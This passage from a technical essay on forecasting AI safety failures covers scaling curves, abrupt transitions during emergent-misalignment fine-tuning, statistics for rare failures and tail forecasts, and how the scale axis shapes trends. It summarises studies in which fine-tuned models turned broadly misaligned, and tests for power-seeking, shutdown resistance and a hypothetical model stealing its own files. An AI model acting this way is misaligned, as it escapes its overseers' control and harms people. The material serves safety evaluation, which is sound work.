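L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Loss therefore reaches a threshold η at a size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). If L∞ is 1.8, N₀ is 0.1B and α is 0.3, a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to a 2.1B model and a threshold of 2.1 to a 5.5B model. In this invented case, an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the predicted size by a factor of 2.6. For a new failure there is a more basic difficulty, since nobody knows the threshold until some model has crossed it.

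The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. The evidence from continuous metrics covers two benchmarks, and neither measures a failure. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later supported the general pattern in a much simpler setting, using small transformers that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples, but all sizes began to resume a recalled sequence at a loss of about 0.065 and to continue one at slightly over 0.1, except in one set-up where the smallest model changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

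### Abrupt changes while a model trains

Researchers can look for sharper transitions by following one model through its training, where measurements take little compute and can be close together. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6M-parameter model to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. They repeated the training with five seeds. At intervals they generated text and calculated several continuous measures, such as the average length of correctly spelled words and how evenly those words were spaced. Loss fell smoothly throughout training, but the measures of word spacing changed sharply between the 230th and 250th of 600 passes through the training text. At around the same time, the average length of correctly spelled words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled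 words peaked and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong interpret the agreement between measures as evidence against a metric artefact. This evidence is weaker than it appears because all the measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if every character is right. The default generation method also took the most probable character each time. Both choices can turn a gradual change in probabilities into a jump, and averaging the results afterwards does not remove the jump. The study would be more convincing if the probabilities of the characters in common words had also changed abruptly.

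There are theoretical reasons to expect some real transitions. Hong and Hong describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Rubin and colleagues showed mathematically that a memorising solution and a general one can compete in a simple two-layer network, and that the network can switch abruptly between them even though each training update is small.

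The most relevant evidence about failures comes from emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the symptoms include claims that humans should be enslaved. Two groups reported in 2025 that behaviour can change in distinct phases during this kind of narrow fine-tuning.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues left the original model fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The team also tracked the adapter's path through training by comparing its direction over the few steps before each point with its direction over the few steps after. A sudden turn would suggest that the model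 had changed internally and that the judge's cut-off had not created the jump.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch divided the change in a model's behaviour into parts. As Schreiber and Goldstein report, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A single measure of total behavioural change would therefore mostly track style, and could place the decline in alignment too early.

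Schreiber and Goldstein's results include a sharp change in a graded score. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the average gap in alignment between the insecure-code model and its secure-code twin stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, then widened quickly. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein reached the same conclusions about which models were misaligned when they counted misaligned answers instead of averaging scores. But the timing varied widely across the seven runs that became misaligned. The last checkpoint without a statistically significant gap ranged from step 8 to step 36, and in Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

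In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted average alignment scores against loss on the fine-tuning data instead of training steps. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so a gradual relation with loss could look like a sudden change against training steps. This does not contradict the late change that Schreiber and Goldstein saw with insecure code. The example Zhang and colleagues show in detail used risky financial advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment early, as the model learned the task itself. Harmful advice is much closer than insecure code to the questions used to measure misalignment.

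Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the link between behaviour and the adapter's path. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment appeared, and the adapter's path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In the later phases, the path wavered whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. One weakness of the comparison is that the turn comes from runs with one very small adapter, while the misalignment rates come from runs with larger adapters throughout the model. Even so, the result casts doubt on a turn in the adapter's path as a general sign of emergent misalignment.

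The researchers also found a false transition in the other direction. After only 40 examples of safe advice, the misaligned model appeared to recover almost completely and then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

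### A transition in training is not a transition across sizes

A single model can change sharply at some training step without a sharp change appearing in the scaling curve, which compares different models, usually after each has finished training. The scaling curve can also change sharply even if no individual model did so during training.

Suppose fine-tuning makes five models switch suddenly from 0% to 40% misaligned answers, and larger models switch sooner, at steps 80, 60, 45, 35 and 28 from smallest to largest. If a researcher stops every run at step 40, the final rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 40% and 40%, which looks like a size threshold between the third and fourth models. Stopping at step 50 puts the threshold between the second and third models, and stopping at step 100 removes it. Suppose instead that all five models switch at step 10, but to 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Every training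 run still contains a jump, but the final misalignment rate rises steadily with model size.

A threshold in loss can connect a sudden change during training to a sudden change across model sizes. If all models change at the same loss, and larger models reach that loss with less training, then among models trained for the same amount, only those above a certain size will have changed. Du and colleagues found this pattern for exam questions. Nobody has established it for emergent misalignment, so the sharp change in one training run of DeepSeek-V3.1 does not support the suggested threshold at 200B parameters.

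### Telling a real jump from an artefact

A steep curve and a true jump look alike when measurements are far apart, and the simplest way to distinguish them is to measure in between. Suppose misalignment rises by 30 percentage points between two checkpoints five steps apart. If a researcher then tests every step and finds rises of about six points each, the change was fast but gradual. If nearly all 30 points fall within one step, it was abrupt. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run, which is too few to tell which occurred. Doing the same check across model sizes requires training new models at intermediate sizes, which can be very expensive.

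The change should also appear in the raw scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. In a test of deception, researchers can check this by recording the log-probabilities of the deceptive answer, the honest answer and a refusal at each checkpoint or model size. If all three follow smooth trends and the model's choice flips where two of them cross, the jump comes from the rule for choosing an answer. If the log-probabilities break from their trends at that point, that rule cannot be the cause.

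Even a real jump in a score may reflect a change in something other than the failure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, addressed this for emergent misalignment by measuring eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They also tracked capability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has only become less competent can score as misaligned. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had very different combinations of behaviours. A jump in the overall rate could therefore come from a single behaviour, or from a model refusing less often. The study compared models before and after fine-tuning, so repeating its measurements at closely spaced checkpoints would be a good test of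 the reported transitions.

Evidence from inside a model is most useful when researchers can intervene on the mechanism it points to. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found an internal feature associated with a toxic persona that strongly predicts emergent misalignment and can be used to control it. This shows that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the feature or the behaviour changes abruptly. A stronger test would be to track the feature in new training runs, check whether it rises sharply at the same step as misalignment each time, and then suppress it to see whether the jump disappears.

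## How small tests hide rare failures

The failure rate measured in a test of n trials is always a multiple of 1/n. If the true rate is far below 1/n, the test will almost certainly find no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that such a test cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. On a scaling plot, the small models then appear never to fail, and the failure seems to begin at the first model that fails often enough for the test to detect.

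Suppose the developer of the six invented models runs the ten-step test 100 times on each:

| Parameters | True failure rate | Expected failures in 100 trials | Chance of seeing none | Expected failures in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.00001% | 0.00001 | almost 100% | 0.001 |
| 1.5B | 0.003% | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.3 |
| 4.5B | 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% | 10 |
| 13.5B | 1.3% | 1.3 | 26% | 135 |
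| 40.5B | 11% | 11 | 0.001% | 1,074 |
| 121.5B | 35% | 35 | almost 0% | 3,487 |

The plot will most likely show no failures for the first three models, one or two for the fourth, and then a steep rise. About one time in four, it will show none for the fourth model either. The failure seems to begin at 4.5B with 10,000 trials per model and at 1.5B with a million, although the models are the same. The same effect explains some of the zeros in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

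### What a result of zero can rule out

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety researchers call the approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first appearance in medical journals to 1975. It works well for samples above about 30. With 10 trials, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation gives 30%.

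If a developer sees no failures in 100 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, so the developer cannot rule out a rate near 3%. The three smallest invented models would probably all get this bound, even though the third fails about 9,500 times as often as the first. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit to 3.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit of such an interval is always zero when a test finds no harmful answers.

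A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when an unsafe model would fail only rarely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time, and a model with half that failure rate would do so 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would favour the safer model by about 14 to 1. To bound a failure rate at one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a model that receives a million queries a day would fail about once a day.

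The formula also requires a count of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's result counted repeated runs at a single task, while Anthropic's counted challenges that a model could attempt 30 times each, so the two counts are not equivalent. A published figure of 0% may also include some failures, since 4 failures in 1,000 trials round to 0%.

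### Zeros on a logarithmic plot

If a test finds zero failures in n trials, an analyst can plot the result at zero on a linear axis, with a bar reaching up to 3/n, the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A logarithmic axis can't show zero because the logarithm of zero is undefined. There, the analyst should draw an arrow pointing down from 3/n and write the number of trials beside it.

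Fitting a line is harder, because analysts often remove the zeros or replace them with a small number, and either choice can bend the result. Suppose five new models, each three times larger than the last, have failure rates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7% and 8.1%. This is an exact power law with a slope of 1, and it gives 24% for a sixth model. With 100 trials each, a typical result is 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 failures. Here is what four treatments of the zeros do to a straight line on logarithmic axes:

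| Treatment | Slope | Forecast for the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the zeros out | 0.95 | 23% |
| Add half a failure to every count | 0.69 | 16% |
| Replace each zero with one in a million | 3.0 | over 900% |
| Fit the line to the counts themselves | 1.1 | 28% |

Adding half a failure places the two smallest models at 0.5%, above their true rates, which flattens the line. Replacing zeros with one in a million lowers the left end so much that the line is three times too steep. Both slopes depend more on the constant the analyst chose than on the small models' data.

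Leaving the zeros out worked here partly by luck. The second model has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 100 trials, which would give it a measured rate of at least 1%, more than three times the true rate. If it fails once, it stays in the fit, the slope drops to 0.67 and the forecast drops to 14%. Among models that rarely fail, leaving out zeros keeps those whose counts happened to come out high and discards the others. The safest option is the method in the last row of the table, which finds the line that makes the observed counts most probable. It can use the zeros as they are because it never takes their logarithm.

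OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used both adjusted and raw failure counts. To compare forecast and actual rates as ratios, it estimated the rate from K failures in N conversations as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which keeps the ratio finite when K is zero. For its preregistered statistical tests, it scored the forecasts against the raw counts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem in the evaluation of methods that estimate tiny probabilities. Common error measures become infinite when a method returns zero, so the paper adds a small constant inside the measure and calculates how much the constant distorts the scores.

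### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

Testers can catch rarer failures by running more trials, but this soon becomes expensive. They can get more information from each query (one input to the model) by measuring the probability that it produces the failure, even when the model's actual answer is harmless. For example, two models may both pass 100 queries, even though the query most likely to cause a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in one model and a one-in-fifty chance in the other.

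Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. For each request, they took each model's most probable answer and 10,000 random samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when judged by its most probable answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 samples. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B failed on ten times as many requests as the 8B model when judged by its most probable answer (16.6%), but on only 1.3 times as many in 10,000 samples (99.5%).

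The larger figures count a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so they depend heavily on the model that judges the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if no answer were. The probability that a single answer to a request is harmful depends less on the judge, because these errors would raise it by only 0.01 percentage points.

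Even 100 samples of one query are unlikely to reveal a failure whose probability is far below 1%. If the failure is a specific piece of text, the tester can instead calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. This takes a single pass through the model and works for very small probabilities, but it leaves out every other wording of the same failure.

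Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which works for any wording. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy, so an answer 100 times as probable in the copy counts as one hundredth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

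### Forecasting the worst query in a larger deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested. They used each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A deployment with more queries is more likely to include an unusually dangerous one, so the highest elicitation probability tends to grow with the number of queries. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries is the value that one query in n exceeds.

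They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of −1.9, −0.8, 0.4 and 4.6. The score spreads out probabilities close to 0 and close to 1, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores can never produce an impossible forecast.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of values above x is

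S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, log S(x) is approximately −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. If the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, the highest individual scores follow the same line.

The theory does not determine which of the three types applies. The researchers expect a Gumbel by analogy with training, where loss falls as a power law with more optimisation. Picking the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst score might follow a similar law. This makes the line worth trying, but we need data to check whether real scores follow it.

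They forecast by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. In a test of 999 queries, the highest score stands for one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for one in 100. Suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2.0 at one in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5, so the line gives −1.0 at one in 10,000 and −0.5 at one in 100,000. The four scores correspond to failure probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1%, 6.6% and 19%. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 such queries would most likely find no failure, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will fail about one time in five.

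### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned misuse. For each of 19 items of dangerous chemical or biological information, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract it. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, computing the probability that each model would respond to a query with one specific sentence containing the information. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

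The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method was usually fairly close but occasionally very wrong. Its average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

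The method's advantage over the baseline was greater when it predicted the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Its average error was 0.8 powers of ten, against 3.7 for the baseline. To get enough high probabilities for this test, the researchers measured the probability of a single key word instead of a whole sentence.

They also studied misaligned choices, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Their forecasts of the misaligned option's highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

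A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key word. In some cases, the highest probability of the key word appearing was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the later queries. The method correctly forecast the rise above 50% in three quarters of these cases. Someone who assumed the highest probability would not grow would have missed all of them.

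### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the fullest later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270M to 32B parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than in any of Jones and colleagues' tests, so they were based on less information about the tail.

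Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the highest scores follow the same line far beyond the test, and that the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of query makes up one in 1,000, a test of 100 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. When the test misses it, the line is fitted only to ordinary queries, and the forecast is too low even though the test and deployment queries come from the same source.

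Fitting only ten points adds noise and bias. The method assigns each score its average rarity, but on a log scale the highest scores tend to be rarer than that. The fitted line then climbs too fast as the number of queries grows, so forecasts are too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. In another experiment on a similar offensive-word score, with ten deployment prompts for every test prompt, Schwarzer and Niekum's average forecast went from too low with 1,000 test prompts to too high with 25,000. Developers therefore can't correct the method with a fixed safety margin.

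Angell and colleagues combined their less compute-intensive probability estimates with extreme value theory to predict the worst case among unseen requests, and the predictions were close. But the task was easy because they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a 30% test set and a 70% deployment set. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice as large as the test set and consisted largely of rewordings of the same requests.

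*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) works towards rare failures in stages instead of relying on the straight line. The method generates prompts, keeps the share that produces the worst behaviour, creates variations that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds lead to behaviour that one original prompt in 10,000 would cause. The paper applies this to answers that run on far too long, using as few as 200 evaluations. The result depends on the artificial starting prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

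### What the method leaves open

Jones and colleagues assume that queries come from the same distribution before and after release. But users may find new uses for a new model, and attackers may adapt to it. OpenAI's deployment simulation measured one part of this problem by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4. Switching between the two sets of conversations changed the rate of each kind of misbehaviour by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is reassuring for ordinary ChatGPT traffic between two similar models, but it is weak evidence about attackers who change their methods. The largest overall forecast error was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

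Jones and colleagues forecast how an existing model's failures scale with the number of queries. Their line cannot predict how often a larger model that has not yet been trained will fail. But elicitation probabilities can improve a plot against model size, because they are measurable in small models even when the count of failures is zero. For example, with a test of 1,000 queries, a developer could plot the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in 100 for each model, which requires no extrapolation.

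Plotting the extrapolated values against model size would be riskier because the forecast error varies by model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's results for the Gemma 3 family, the true maximum was 55 times the forecast for the 270M model, 5 times for the 1B model and 246 times for the 27B model. These figures come from each model's worst deployment size, so they are not directly comparable. Still, errors that differ this much could create a trend across model sizes or hide a real one.

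## How the choice of scale axis changes the trend

Plotting the same failure rates against a different measure of scale can steepen, flatten or reverse the trend, because models such as Gopher and Chinchilla can differ greatly in size but little in training compute.

### Parameters

Parameter count is the simplest axis because developers choose it before training and, for open models, publish it. But models of different sizes usually differ in other ways. Developers tend to train larger models on more tokens, and different developers use different training text. The models also differ in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. If a 70B model deceives users less often than a 7B model, any of these differences could be the reason.

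*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scores the capabilities of chat models using general benchmarks. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, while Falcon 40B, which has five times as many parameters, scored 0.54. Llama-2 7B, which is almost the same size as Llama-3 8B but one generation older, scored −1.86. The gap between these two Llama models is 3.0, nearly as large as the gap of 3.5 between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B. When a parameter axis mixes generations, improvements in training can therefore matter about as much as a ninefold difference in size.

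Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the choice of axis because their total and active parameter counts differ. Suppose that ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, fail in 10% of trials at 4B parameters and 20% at 40B. A mixture-of-experts model with 400B total parameters, 40B of them active for each token, also fails in 20% of trials. If the analyst plots active parameters, this model fits the trend exactly. If the analyst plots total parameters on a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the two ordinary models predicts a 30% failure rate at 400B, so the observed 20% makes the trend seem to level off.

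Total parameters are a better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to how much computation it does per token, so neither count is always the right one. Schreiber and Goldstein used total parameters, so their suggested 200B threshold for emergent misalignment might move or disappear if they counted active ones.

### Training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, because each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter. A 10B model trained on 200B tokens and a 2B model trained on a trillion tokens both come to 1.2×10^22 FLOP, so they share a point on the compute axis even though they differ fivefold in both size and amount of training data. The estimate leaves out post-training.

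Researchers have disagreed about how best to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan's estimate implies a model 7.6 times larger trained on 1.3 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's implies multiplying both by about 3.2.

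How a failure rate changes with compute depends on how developers divide that compute between parameters and training text. Suppose the rate rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters and doesn't depend on the amount of text. If developers increase parameters in proportion to C^a, where C is compute, each tenfold increase in compute raises the failure rate by 10a points, which is 8.8 points under Kaplan's rule and 5 under Hoffmann's. A forecaster who fits a line against compute using models built by one rule will mispredict the failure rate of a larger model built by the other, even though the rate depends on parameters in the same way under both rules.

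Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated why the two exponents were so different. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5M to 901M parameters, in more than 900 runs. They started with a close imitation of Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it in stages. The last column here extends each fitted line to the compute used for Chinchilla, which has about 70B parameters:

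| Set-up | Exponent (95% interval) | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 787B |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 292B |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 183B |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 77B |

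The first correction is to count the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities and which Kaplan and colleagues left out. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving it out misses about 10% of the compute for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. As a simplified example, suppose compute grows 1,000-fold across an experiment and the best model size grows 32-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the smallest model's size and compute but almost none of the largest model's, both seem to grow ten times as much. Model size then seems to grow 320-fold and compute 10,000-fold, which raises the exponent to about 0.63.

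The other corrections concern training. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers raise it gradually during a warm-up at the start. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6B tokens whatever the model's size, so some small models were still warming up when they reached their best token count. Small models also trained for too few steps, because each step processed a large batch of text. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate later in training, but correcting the decay only lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

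At every stage, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained more than 99% of the variation in the best model size. The errors shrank steadily as models grew, so they changed the line's slope without visibly bending it. The confidence intervals did not reveal these errors either, because they describe the noise around the line and leave out mistakes that affect all the points. A second training dataset gave similar exponents. The forecasts of model size differ by a factor of about 40 because they extend the lines to more than 20,000 times the compute of the largest experiments.

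Porian and colleagues note that these errors should matter less at larger scales, but forecasts from small models rely on the range where the errors are largest. A safety researcher who fine-tunes a 1B model and a 70B model with identical settings could see a trend in failures because the settings suit one size better than the other.

### Capability scores

A capability score places models by what they can do, regardless of how much compute or text was used to train them. Benchmark results are easier to compare between developers than loss, which Du and colleagues used as their axis. Outsiders can also obtain benchmark results for commercial models whose size and compute are secret.

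Ren and colleagues tested each model on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as math, medicine and everyday reasoning. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them into a weighted sum,

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which chooses them to spread the models' scores as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. If there were only two benchmarks, with a positive correlation r, both weights would be 0.71 and the score would capture a share (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. For r = 0.6, that is 80%. With 12 benchmarks, the score captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not yet had post-training.

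The score has no natural unit and depends on which models are in the study. Adding weak models lowers the average on each benchmark, so the models already in the study rise relative to that average.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the same analysis to 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks. One component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and three together captured about 97%. They then used these components to predict results on more complex tasks. In the simplest version, with one component,

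ln(E/(1 − E)) = βS + α,

where E is the result on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and α are constants fitted to the data. This makes E a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in S.

Abilities that other researchers had called emergent followed smooth sigmoids on this axis. Fits to models weaker than Llama-2 7B accurately predicted how stronger models performed, and fits to models weaker than GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. Part of the advantage is that 77 models leave fewer gaps along the axis than a single family, which often has only three to five.

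But the horizontal axis in these plots changes from task to task. For each task, Ruan and colleagues chose the combination of components that fitted it best, so we should expect a fairly smooth curve among the models used for fitting. Their accurate predictions for stronger models are much better evidence, because those models were not used in the fit.

### How stretching an axis changes sharpness

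Within each family that Ruan and colleagues plotted, the capability score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the score in the Llama-2 family and only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. Suppose a failure rate climbs from 10% to 90% while the score rises by 0.26. A family improving as fast as Llama-2 would pass through this range with about three times as much compute, while one improving as slowly as OPT would need 100 times as much. On a compute axis, the failure would look abrupt in the first family and gradual in the second, although it depends on capability in the same way in both.

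Ruan and colleagues made their axis easier to read by converting capability into "Llama-2 FLOPs", the compute a Llama-2 model would need to perform equally well. The choice of reference family affects how steep the curves look. With a score based only on the first component, replacing Llama-2 with OPT would spread the same models over four times as many powers of ten and make every sigmoid look four times as gradual.

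Benchmarks can also compress the top of the scale when they become too easy. In this invented example, the failure rate rises steadily with the logarithm of compute:

| Relative compute | Failure rate | Benchmark accuracy | Log odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 30% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 96.4% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 98.8% | 4.4 |

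When benchmark accuracy is the scale axis, the first ten-point rise in failures spans 25 points of accuracy and the last spans only 2.4. Failures appear to rise suddenly among the best models because the benchmark no longer separates them. Plotting failures against the log odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the odds) makes the line straight again.

An analyst can straighten any curve that always rises by spacing the models along the horizontal axis according to their failure rates. Such a plot would be useless for forecasting, because the analyst would need to know the next model's failure rate to place it on the axis. Developers know a model's parameters and planned compute before they train it, but they have to forecast its capability score. If the failure rate rises by 20 percentage points per unit of score, an error of 0.5 units in the forecast score adds an error of 10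 percentage points to the predicted failure rate.

### When the score and the failure need the same skills

A capability score can track a failure rate very closely because both depend on the same skills. Suppose the developer of the six invented models scores them on ten-step office jobs, and each step is as hard as a step in stealing a copy of their own files, which also takes ten. Each model then succeeds at the office jobs and the theft at the same rate, so plotting one rate against the other gives a straight line. The plot shows that models that can finish long office jobs can also finish a long theft, but not whether larger models are more inclined to steal. It also can't be used to predict the seventh model's failure rate without first predicting its success rate on office jobs, which jumps with model size in the same way.

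The circularity is more direct if the failure test is itself part of the score. Even if eight benchmarks were uncorrelated with one another, each would correlate at 1/√8, or about 0.35, with their equally weighted sum. Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks included TruthfulQA, but its weight in the first component was only 0.08, so including it would do little to inflate a correlation between truthfulness and that component. Shared skills are a harder problem, because even with the failure test removed from the score, the remaining benchmarks still depend on some of the same skills.

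Training compute provides a partial check because it is measured without test questions. Ren and colleagues ranked models by their scores on several safety benchmarks and correlated those rankings with rankings by compute and by capability score. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations, the correlation was 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with compute. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was about 0.62 with both. Compute estimates were available for only 21 of the 26 chat models, but the similar results make it unlikely that overlap between benchmarks explains the strong correlations.

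Researchers often use both tests to measure alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues concluded that the tests largely measure capability, and warned that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one.

### Failures that depend on willingness

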